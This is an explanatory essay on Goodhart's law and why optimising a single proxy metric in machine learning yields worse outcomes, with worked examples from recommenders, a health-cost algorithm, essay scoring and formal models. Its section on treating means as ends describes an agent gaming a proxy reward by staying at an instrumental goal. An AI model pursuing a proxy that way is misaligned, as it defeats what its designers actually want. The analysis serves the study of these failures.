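# Why optimising a single metric in machine learning can produce worse outcomes than intended

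## The claim, and what metrics, proxies and optimisers are

Machine learning is a way of building software that improves at a task by adjusting itself to data, without a programmer writing out the rules. People measure this improvement with a metric, which is a number they compute from data and use to judge or steer the system. The metric may be the share of photographs the software labels correctly, the minutes people spend watching what it recommends, or the mark a judge gives its answers. The goal is what the people who chose the metric actually want. Often they cannot measure it directly, as when they want patients to stay healthy or pupils to learn to write. A proxy is a metric that stands in for a goal of this kind.

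Since the 1970s, economists and social scientists have observed that a proxy tends to become a worse measure once people make it a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. In the blog post *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019), Rachel Thomas argued that AI makes this problem much more serious because it is so good at raising numbers. Thomas and David Uminsky then expanded the post into a paper, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020), which concludes that a system that optimises only its metric ends up far from the best result.

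### How a learning system optimises a number

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, which textbooks write together as θ. Training starts from a loss function J(θ), which turns the model's mistakes on a set of examples into a single figure, low when the mistakes are few or small. The computer works out the gradient of J, meaning how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

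θ(new) = θ(old) − η × gradient of J at θ(old)

Here η is the step size. For example, suppose a model with one parameter predicts θ replies for a post that received 3, and the loss is the squared error, (θ − 3)². At θ = 0 the loss is 9 and the gradient is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter moves to 0.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step moves the parameter to 1.08 and the loss drops to about 3.69. Large models repeat this process with billions of parameters, and J is the only objective used in the calculation.

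Somebody has to choose J, and Thomas and Uminsky list some of the decisions involved: whether a partly right answer earns credit, how much a false alarm should count relative to a miss, and whether many medium errors are worse than a rare large one.

The loss is seldom the number that a company watches. Gradient steps need a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters. Accuracy changes in jumps, because each label is either right or wrong, so engineers train an image classifier on a smoother substitute and check its accuracy afterwards. The company then checks another metric, perhaps the number of active users, in an A/B test, which gives one random group of people the new version and another group the old one. *Optimizing things* (2014), a practitioner's blog post subtitled "everything is a proxy for a proxy for a proxy", lists what a growing company wants from such a business metric.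 It should correlate highly with shareholder value, work in an experiment, give a quick answer and contain little noise. Only the first requirement concerns a goal, that of the shareholders, and the other three make measurement easier.

The loss is a proxy for accuracy on new examples, which is a proxy for the business metric, which is a proxy for the company's success, which is a proxy for whatever good the product does its users. Any of these can improve without improving the next. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* describes how designers write an objective function that reduces complicated inputs to one number representing an abstract goal, and the system chooses the options that maximise it.

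### A recommender, step by step

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user, typically in a repeating loop. Many recommender systems use engagement to guide these choices. Engagement is recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent.

1. The software collects candidates, perhaps a few hundred posts out of millions, from accounts the user follows and others like them.
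2. Trained models predict, for each post, the probability that this user will click, like or reply.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, and adds up the results to get a score.
4. It sorts the posts by score and displays them in that order.
5. It logs what the user does.
6. Engineers retrain the models on the new log, and the loop starts again.

Suppose a click has weight 1, a like 2 and a reply 10, and three posts compete for the top of the feed. All the figures here are invented. The last column shows the user's own considered rating, from 0 to 10, which the system does not have.

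| Post | Click | Like | Reply | Score | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.60 | 6 |
| An explainer on new bus routes | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 8 |
| An insulting post about the next town | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.45 | 2 |

The photo's score, for instance, is 1 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.60. The insult goes to the top. The user sees it and writes an angry reply, and the log records another reply to an insult. The explainer ranks third, where the user may never reach it, so it may produce no data.

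The order follows from the weights, not from a malfunction, and the predictions may be exactly right. If the weight of a reply drops from 10 to 2, the photo ranks first with a score of 1.20, ahead of the insult at 0.85 and the explainer at 0.64. If only clicks count, the explainer ranks first.

This loop involves two kinds of optimisation. Training lowers the loss, which makes the predictions more accurate. Sorting picks whatever scores highest, and this creates the optimisation pressure on the proxy. Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches for options that score high on the metric. Picking the best of three posts applies mild pressure. The pressure is much stronger when the system picks the best of several hundred for every user, many times a day, while engineers tune the weights to raise engagement further.

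### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they adopted targets for the quantity of money, which they hoped to manage. Each country chose the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (Hacche, 1974) reports that an earlier study had judged equations describing this relationship in Britain accurate enough to guide policy. The British authorities introduced a new system of credit control in September 1971, and the Bank of England's *A transactions demand for money* reports that the equations failed to forecast at all accurately in the following years.

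The economist Charles Goodhart examined this experience in a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, reprinted as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*. Goodhart's law comes from his remark there that a regularity observed by statisticians "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation. The oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 would have weakened many economic relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown looked most extreme for the aggregates that banks had targeted. He gives two reasons. The first is that people change their behaviour when the authorities change how they control it, which economists call the Lucas critique. The second is that authorities that have announced a target like to be seen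 hitting it, so they may tolerate manipulation.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar rule in the mid-1970s through work on evaluating social programmes. Campbell wrote that the more decisions depend on a social statistic, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One example was the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police force solves. A force under pressure to raise it could leave a complaint unrecorded until it had solved the case. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose work Campbell drew on, believed that many of those confessions were false. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census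 had hardly any. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided jobs and money, while nobody had used the census for political decisions until recently. Campbell acknowledged that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

*Building less-flawed metrics* says that Campbell's idea probably came before Goodhart's and that the two differ. Campbell saw participants exploiting a metric, while Goodhart saw an inference about a system fail when the rules changed.

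The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." It appeared in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article on the audit of British universities, and followed an earlier phrasing by Keith Hoskin. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* describes how this happens in universities, where researchers whose livelihood depends on countable output change what they do, and their managers change what they accept as quality.

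Goodhart's and Strathern's wordings cover only the measure, which can become useless while the thing it measured stays as good as ever or even improves. Campbell's wording also covers damage to the process being measured.

### Thomas and Uminsky's argument

Put in order, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Most current AI methods work by optimising a metric.
2. The metric is a proxy, because nobody can measure many of the things that people care about.
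3. A proxy tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.
4. AI is more efficient at optimising metrics than earlier methods were, so it heightens the risk.
5. Therefore optimising metrics with AI leads to outcomes that are far from optimal.

Thomas and Uminsky draw four principles from case studies. First, any metric is just a proxy for what people care about. Clicks stand in for what users like, test scores for good teaching, and arrests for crime. Second, people can, and will, game metrics by raising their scores without doing what the designers wanted to reward. Third, metrics tend to overemphasise the short term, since a click rate or a quarter's earnings is much easier to measure than trust that builds up over years. Fourth, many online metrics come from highly addictive environments. A click on a site designed to exploit impulse, where the designers have already narrowed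 the choices, is weak evidence of what the same person would pick in a healthier setting. They add that this last problem reflects technology companies' current practice and is not inherent in metrics.

Thomas and Uminsky (2022), in *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI*, the journal version, attribute the success of deep learning to its "unreasonable effectiveness" at metric optimisation, meaning at improving the score. A weak search for a higher score mostly finds the obvious ways to get one, which are the ways the designers had in mind. A strong search also finds the others. A result can therefore be optimal by the metric but far from optimal by the standard the designers care about, which explains what Thomas and Uminsky call a grand contradiction, that optimising leads to results far from optimal. In the example above, the top post has the highest score of the three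 but is the least worthwhile.

How well do the premises hold up? That AI methods optimise metrics is true almost by definition, and Thomas and Uminsky say as much: deep learning is a process in which the measure is the target. Yet the target in that definition is the training loss, and lowering the loss does not by itself put pressure on anyone. A model that predicts replies perfectly changes nothing in the world until somebody sorts posts by its predictions. Goodhart's law applies to the sorting, and an argument that moves straight from "training minimises a loss" to "Goodhart's law applies" has skipped a step. (The 2020 paper also cites the mathematician's definition of a metric, a rule for the distance between two points. Nothing depends on it. A click rate is not a distance.)

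The premise that AI heightens the risk is a reasonable inference. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes the same inference, arguing that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, and that AI supplies more of it. Neither work measures how much the gap between the proxy and the goal widens when an algorithm replaces a manager using a spreadsheet.

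The conclusion rests on cases from recommendation, schools, health care and banking in which something went wrong. Cases chosen that way show that this can happen but not how often, because nobody has counted the metrics that worked. One of the lead examples, that recommendation algorithms contribute to radicalisation, also looks less settled now. The studies covered by the review *Consensus or conflict* do not show a uniform effect. Thomas and Uminsky also vary the strength of their claim, writing in one place that metric optimisation "often leads to" bad consequences and in another, without the "often", that it "results in far from optimal outcomes". Their remedies, which include using several metrics at once and consulting the people affected, are meant to keep metrics "in their proper place", not to abolish them.

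### Three meanings of "worse than intended"

Much of the disagreement over this argument is about what "worse" means. M(x) is the proxy's value at option x and G(x) is the goal's value, both on the same scale. The discrepancy is M(x) − G(x). The system picks m, the option with the highest proxy value, and s is whatever people had before.

| The outcome is worse than | Condition | Evidence it takes |
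|---|---|---|
| the best attainable | G(m) is below the highest G(x) on offer | a better option that someone could actually have found |
| the metric reports | G(m) is below M(m) | a separate measurement of the goal for the chosen options |
| the starting point | G(m) is below G(s) | a comparison with people who did not get the optimised system |

In the example, the insult is worth 2 and the explainer 8, so the outcome is 6 points worse than the best attainable. If the company had used old surveys to equate a score of 2.45 with a worth of 9, the outcome would also be 7 points worse than the metric indicates. Whether it is worse than the starting point depends on what used to be at the top of the feed. If that was the friend's photo, the user has gone from 6 to 2. If it was an advertisement worth 1, the user is better off than before, but the other two shortfalls are unchanged.

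An outcome that is worse than the starting point is also worse than the best attainable outcome, as long as the old option is still available. But an outcome can fall short of the best attainable and still improve on the starting point. An outcome can also be worse than its metric score even when the best option was chosen. For example, if three options are truly worth 3, 5 and 7 and their scores are 4, 6 and 9, the best option has the highest score, but that score is 2 too high.

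The claim that a system falls short of the best attainable result is by far the easiest of these charges to make, since almost any imperfect proxy will sometimes pick the wrong option. The size of the loss matters, as does whether anyone had a practical way to avoid it. An ideal ranking based on knowledge that no company could obtain is a poor comparison. The charge that people end up worse off than they began is the hardest to prove. Proving it requires something like a randomised experiment that compares a group using the optimised system with a group not using it, and measures the goal in both groups with something other than the proxy. A rise in engagement is not enough to answer any of the three questions.

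"Far from optimal" literally means worse than the best attainable outcome. But the harms that make Thomas and Uminsky's paper urgent, such as radicalised viewers and unfairly dismissed teachers, suggest that people end up worse off than before. An imperfect proxy alone is not enough to cause that. A metric that always read exactly 2 points too high, for example, would still rank every option correctly, so it would not harm the choice. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth therefore asks under which conditions maximising a proxy is harmful.

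### Proxy failure, overfitting and measurement error

Proxy failure occurs when raising the proxy eventually lowers the goal. The two typically rise together at first, because they overlap, and then diverge. If a feed's value to its users goes from 5 to 8 and then down to 6 while engagement climbs throughout, engagement has failed as a proxy, even though users are still better off than at the start. Optimising engagement further might lower the value to 3.

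Proxy failure resembles overfitting, in which a model does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones. Training examples stand in for all future cases much as replies stand in for worth, and in both situations results on the substitute can keep improving after the real results have stopped. With overfitting, the metric is the same in both places and only the data differ, so the standard check is to hold some examples back, test on those, and stop training when the results on them begin to get worse. This check does not detect proxy failure. A model that predicts replies as accurately for new users as for old ones has not overfitted, but it still puts the insult at the top. More data generally reduces overfitting, but no amount of data on who replies to what establishes what a reply is worth.

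Measurement error exists whether or not anyone acts on the measurement, but proxy failure occurs only when someone uses the measurement to make choices, and it gets worse the more strongly they optimise for it. A bathroom scale that reads a kilogram too heavy does so for everyone, so it still shows which of two people weighs more. Random errors largely cancel over many readings.

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways in which optimisation breaks the link between proxy and goal into four causes.

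- Regressional: picking the options with the highest readings also picks the ones whose errors happen to flatter them.
- Extremal: pushing the metric to extreme values can lead into conditions where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits.
- Causal: acting on the metric, or on something that connects it to the goal, can cut the connection, as when a teacher raises grades by altering the grades.
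- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, learn what the metric rewards and supply that, like the townspeople in a perhaps legendary story from colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The regressional cause is the mildest, and the only one that affects every imperfect measure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Options chosen for high proxy scores then tend to achieve less of the goal than their scores suggest, but they are still better on average than options picked at random. This effect may have contributed to Goodhart's own case. Central banks chose the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record, and that record was partly luck, so the aggregate could be expected to become less steady even if no bank or borrower had changed its behaviour.

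## What a metric leaves out

When a metric leaves out something that matters to the goal, some of its errors always push the score in the same direction, unlike random noise. These errors exist before anyone tries to raise the score.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes for patients with complex needs. Because the programmes pay for dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments, places are expensive, and health systems want to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Medical records do not measure that benefit, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The companies that build the selection software usually predict next year's medical costs instead of next year's needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

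*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines one widely used product. Researchers usually have to test commercial software from the outside, but this team had its inputs, objective and scores, and the patients' medical records. The main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all receiving primary care through a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total costs for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

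The software predicted cost similarly for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The scores were a much worse guide to illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

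Both findings can be true because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but insurance does not provide transport to a clinic or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, since the gap was in the costs themselves.

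To estimate how much this mattered, the team simulated a different selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real predictor would probably raise the share by less, because the swaps used patients' actual health in the year the software was meant to predict.

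A second experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could do. The team trained three new predictors that differed only in their label, the quantity a model learns to predict. The table describes the patients whom each predictor placed in its top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
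| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Moving from the first label to the last reduces the group's share of costs by about a quarter, raises its share of illness by about 40%, and nearly doubles the proportion of Black patients in it. All three labels are defensible, and a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice.

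The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

Doctors corrected only a little of the error in the scores, although they had information from patients' records and made many of the enrolment decisions. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from each band of scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have made it 26.9%.

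This is strong evidence that a better result than the cost label's was attainable, because the better label used data that the manufacturer already had. The study cannot show whether Black patients were worse off than they would have been without any software, because it had no comparison group without the software. It also did not follow patients to find out whether a different selection improved their health.

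### Strokes nobody recorded, essays nobody read

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition usually enters the record only after a doctor has looked for it. Thomas and Uminsky describe an earlier project in which Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the factors in a patient's medical record that best predicted a future stroke. Several of the strongest predictors, including accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, made no sense as causes of stroke.

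These all involve a visit to a doctor. In a stroke, part of the brain loses its oxygen supply, but the data recorded strokes as billing codes. To get the code, a person had to seek care, have the right tests and receive the diagnosis. People without insurance, childcare or paid time off were less likely to get that far, and so were people whose symptoms doctors tended to misread. The model had largely learned to identify heavy users of health care. A hospital that used it to target stroke prevention would have directed help disproportionately to people who already saw doctors often.

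Essay-scoring software also leaves out parts of good writing. Thomas and Uminsky report that at least 22 American states used programs that focus on features such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and subject-verb agreement. These features are easy to count, and good writers tend to do well on them. Whether an essay makes sense or has an original idea is much harder to measure.

In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman describes a program built to demonstrate the gap between essay scores and writing quality. It writes incoherent essays full of the features that scoring engines reward. Perelman reports that these essays consistently scored high on every engine tested. One of the engines, the Educational Testing Service's e-rater, supplied one of the two scores for each essay in the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to postgraduate study.

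ETS researchers responded with a detector. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) found that a scoring system could flag the generated essays without harming a large set of essays written in good faith. They also urged developers to keep widening the range of writing skills that their systems measure. This second recommendation matters more, because detecting one kind of nonsense leaves the scoring of all other essays unchanged, and scoring systems still need to account for coherence.

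A high mark for a nonsense essay proves that the score omits meaning, but not how often the software misjudges real students' essays. For most groups of test-takers, average scores from e-rater and from human readers were almost identical. Ramineni and Williamson (2018) examined the groups with notable differences in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*. Essays from mainland China, for example, scored higher on average with the software than with human graders. Thomas and Uminsky suggest that some of these students may have used memorised passages, which would add length and sophisticated words whether or not they fitted the question. A proxy can therefore work well on average and still fail for an identifiable group, as the cost label did.

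### Why the omitted features fall to their minimum

In all these cases the metric was fixed, and people only used it to rank patients or essays. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of what happens when a system keeps changing the world to raise an incomplete metric. The model has five parts.

- A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each feature that people care about.
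- True utility, U(s), is the goal. It rises whenever any feature rises.
- The resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also rises with every feature, so more of anything uses up some of a shared budget.
- Each feature i has a lower bound, bᵢ, below which it cannot go.
- Proxy utility depends on only some of the features, fewer than L, and rises with each of those.

The system moves between possible states until proxy utility is as high as the constraint allows. The model includes no other assumptions about how the system gets there.

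Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound in that state. Their proof starts by assuming that the system has stopped at a state where some omitted feature k is still above its lower bound.

1. Lower k by a small amount, ε. The proxy does not depend on k, so its value stays the same.
2. Because k used some of the budget, there is now a little to spare.
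3. Spend it on raising a feature j that the proxy does include, by a small amount δ. The proxy goes up.
4. The state in which the system stopped was therefore not the one with the highest proxy utility, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument applies to any omitted feature, however much people value it, as long as the feature uses resources that could go towards something the proxy measures. No part of the system has to be designed to remove the feature.

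Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the space on a screen. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers have the system optimise only revenue and engagement quality. The feed begins in chronological or random order, with plenty of diversity and well-being. As the system optimises, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens when any other pair of features is the proxy.

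The best state has 5 of each of the four features, for a total of 20. If the lower bounds are 0 and the proxy is the sum of its two features, the system ends with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that reducing an omitted feature to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth gives a case where it is the best outcome available. Two features, x and y, cannot be negative and can add up to at most 5. True utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Maximising the proxy sets y to 5 and x to 0. This also maximises true utility, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and takes up the same amount of the total. The theorem therefore needs another premise to imply harm.

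### A worked example

Neth's main example also has two features, which could be happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can be negative. True utility is x + y, and the constraint is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each further unit of a feature takes twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best state divides the budget equally, so 2^x = 2^y = 10, both features are about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64.

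Now suppose nobody can measure beauty, so the system maximises x alone. It ends at y = 0, where 2^y = 1. That leaves 19 for 2^x, so x and true utility are both about 4.25.

The system ends with a true utility of about 4.25, well below 6.64. Whether this is a loss depends on where it started. It is about 1.75 lower than at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but about 0.25 higher than at (2, 2), where it is 4.

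Every route leads to the same end state, but the route taken still matters. Suppose the system starts at (2, 2), uses up the spare budget first, and gives up beauty only when it has to.

| x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.1 | 1.51 | 5.61 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Up to x = 4 the proxy is an excellent guide, and both numbers rise together. Raising x by the last quarter of a unit then lowers y by two units. At (4, 2), a small increase in x takes 4 times as much budget as the same increase in y, and at the end it takes 19 times as much. Most of the benefit comes early, and most of that early benefit is lost by the end, so proxy failure occurs here even though the final state is slightly better than the first.

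### When does the loss have to occur?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the set of all states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least that level, ignoring the lower bounds, is closed and bounded. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must either exceed the budget or drop below the chosen level. Diminishing returns tend to make this condition hold. As a feature increases, each additional unit adds less utility or uses more resources, so a trade that was worthwhile at first eventually stops being so.

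They prove that Compactness holds exactly when the following condition does. For any proxy that leaves out at least one feature, and any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually push true utility to that level or below it if the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough.

Neth's example satisfies Compactness, and changing the lower bound on beauty illustrates the theorem. If beauty can fall to −10, the system drives it there, x rises only to about 4.32, and true utility is about −5.7. If beauty can fall to −100, true utility ends near −95.7. The system will reduce beauty by almost any amount to gain less than a tenth of a unit of x.

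One of Neth's two objections is that Compactness is too weak, because the harm depends on the lower bounds. With the bound at 0, a system starting from (2, 2) leaves people better off, even though Compactness holds. The theorem shows that things would go badly if an omitted feature could fall far enough, but in a real case it might not be able to fall that far.

Neth also argues that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. Suppose true utility is 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks states in the same order as x + y, so a system maximising x makes the same bad trade as before. But Compactness fails, because every state has a utility above 0. The set of feasible states with utility of at least 0 therefore includes all feasible states, and without the lower bounds these extend downwards forever. Since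 rescaling utility can make Compactness fail without changing any ranking or choice, Compactness does not identify what causes the harm.

Neth replaces it with two conditions about balance.

**Minimal Balance:** in every possible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound.

Actual balance means that at least one feature the metric omits is now above its lower bound, and that any possible state with that feature at its lower bound would be worse than the present one.

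By the theorem, omitted features end at their minimum. If Minimal Balance holds, the system therefore cannot end in the best state, because some omitted feature must be above its minimum there. If Actual Balance holds, the theorem implies that the system ends in a state worse than the one it started from. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. Giving up a little significance per paper for many more papers might be a good trade. But if publishing only insignificant papers, however many, would make the department's research worse than it is today, Actual Balance holds and the policy eventually does harm.

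These conditions also require less precise information about what people value. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on the order in which people rank states. The rescaling that made Compactness fail doesn't affect either condition.

However, Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is meant to support. The theorem establishes that an omitted feature ends at its minimum, and Actual Balance is the premise that any such state is worse than the present. The mathematics then adds little, and the remaining question is whether the premise is true of a particular hospital or feed. That question is still useful because people can investigate it. For the recommender, they would ask whether users would prefer today's feed to one with no diversity at all and as much revenue and engagement as possible. Neth defends the premise more generally by arguing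 that the world is already somewhat balanced and that there is usually some reason for the way things are. This seems more plausible for a long-established institution than for a new product with an arbitrary starting point.

### Two measures of loss

Neth also measures how much a proxy costs. Let s* be the state that maximises the proxy and s₀ the starting state.

- Ideal proxy loss = (highest possible U) − U(s*)
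- Actual proxy loss = U(s₀) − U(s*)

Ideal proxy loss compares the outcome with the best attainable, and actual proxy loss compares it with the starting point.

| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| True utility at the start | 6 | 4 |
| True utility after maximising x | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Minimal Balance | holds | holds |
| Actual Balance | holds | fails |
| Ideal proxy loss | 2.40 | 2.40 |
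| Actual proxy loss | 1.75 | −0.25 |

The ideal loss also limits how much utility it is worth giving up for a better measure. If measuring beauty and maximising true utility used up 1 unit, the net result would be about 5.64, well above the crude proxy's 4.25. If it used up 3 units, the net result would be 3.64 and the crude proxy would be the better choice, though someone starting from (3, 3) would do better still by changing nothing.

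### Where the model does not apply

All these results describe where optimisation ends up. The model doesn't specify how fast optimisation proceeds, so it cannot predict whether true utility will start to fall next week or in fifty years. A company could stop optimising while the proxy and the goal were still rising together, or change the proxy when they began to diverge.

The model also assumes that the system can predict exactly which state each change will produce. Neth suggests that one way to add uncertainty is to treat each number as the expected value of a feature, but this ignores any concern people have about how the features vary together. The model also leaves out outside events that could change the state and people's reactions, such as writing posts to suit the ranking or leaving the service because the feed has become unpleasant.

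The shared budget is the premise that most often looks doubtful. The proof requires that cutting an omitted feature frees resources for an included one, but sometimes it frees none. Making a slow web page load faster, for example, may both increase clicks and save readers' time, and slowing it down again would not produce more clicks. In other cases the system cannot change the omitted feature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the omitted features stay fixed, and the proxy values the included ones as people do, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. They add that keeping a large and partly unknown set of features fixed is difficult in practice.

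The health algorithm does not fit the model well either. Its proxy was cost, a separate quantity that usually rises and falls with need, rather than a partial list of the things that matter about health. Neth shows that the theorem can cover proxies of this kind. If people care only about x, and a system maximises y while both draw on the same budget, x still falls to its minimum. But the hospital used predicted costs to choose patients, not to raise anyone's medical costs, and the error in those predictions was there from the start. The theorem describes a further danger that would arise if someone made the cost figure a target and kept trying to increase it.

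A proxy can also fail because of something it includes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent with a terminal goal, which is valuable in itself, and an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards it. Reaching the terminal goal gives a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives a reward of M/20. Suppose M is 1,000 and each round trip takes 1,000 steps. An agent that pursues the terminal goal averages about 1 unit of proxy reward per step, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets 50. The agent with the highest proxy reward therefore never goes on to the terminal goal.

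## Selecting for errors in the measure

Even a metric that leaves nothing out contains some error, which is enough to produce the regressional effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. In their simple model, each option has a score of

M = G + ξ

where M and G are again the proxy and the goal, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy. An option can reach a high M through a high G, a high ξ or some of both. Picking the highest M therefore tends to pick a high ξ too, even if ξ averages zero across all options and has no connection with G. How much harm this does depends on how common very large discrepancies are, and on which options have them.

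### Normal errors

Suppose G and ξ are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They contribute equally to M, so the expected value of G given M is M/2. An option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average.

M is then also normal, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest M among 1,000 options averages about 4.58. On average, half of that is G and half is ξ. The table gives expected values.

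| | 1,000 options | 1,000,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Highest M | 4.58 | 6.88 |
| G of the option with the highest M | 2.29 | 3.44 |
| ξ of the option with the highest M | 2.29 | 3.44 |
| G when choosing by G directly | 3.24 | 4.86 |

A random option has an expected G of 0, so choosing by the proxy achieves about 71% of the gain from choosing by G itself. With a million options instead of a thousand, the expected G of the chosen option rises, but the gap between its score and its G widens from 2.29 to 3.44, and its shortfall from the best option grows from 0.95 to 1.42. This effect alone therefore makes results fall short of both the score and the best attainable G, but doesn't make them decline. Anyone who knows the two variances can correct the forecast of G by halving every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

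The proxy becomes worse at telling options apart near the top. The correlation between M and G is 0.71 across all options, but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by M, because their M scores are close together while the gaps between M and G still vary widely. Strathern's statement that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target is true here, even though G keeps rising as selection gets stronger.

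### Heavier tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly the probability falls at extreme values. It falls very fast in a normal distribution, but more slowly than any exponential curve in a heavy-tailed one, so a few heavy-tailed values are enormous, as with financial returns. If two independent normal values add up to 6, the most likely combination is 3 and 3. But if two heavy-tailed values have a very large total, one is probably enormous and the other ordinary.

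For example, suppose half of all options are good (G = 1) and half are poor (G = 0), and someone picks at random among those scoring above a threshold. The table shows the chance of picking a good option when ξ follows a standard normal distribution, an exponential distribution (the chance of exceeding x is e^−x), or a power law (the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, for x above 1).

| Threshold for M | Normal ξ | Exponential ξ | Power-law ξ |
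|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |

To pass a threshold of 10, a good option needs a discrepancy above 9 and a poor one needs a discrepancy above 10. Under the normal distribution, a discrepancy above 9 is far more likely than one above 10. Under the power law, it is only 1.37 times as likely, so good options lose most of their advantage.

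Under the power law, a threshold of 2 keeps 56% of the options and a threshold of 10 keeps about one in 840. The best policy is to reject fewer than half. This can't be seen from ordinary summary statistics. The power-law discrepancy has a smaller standard deviation than the normal one (0.87 against 1), and its proxy correlates more strongly with the goal overall (0.50 against 0.45).

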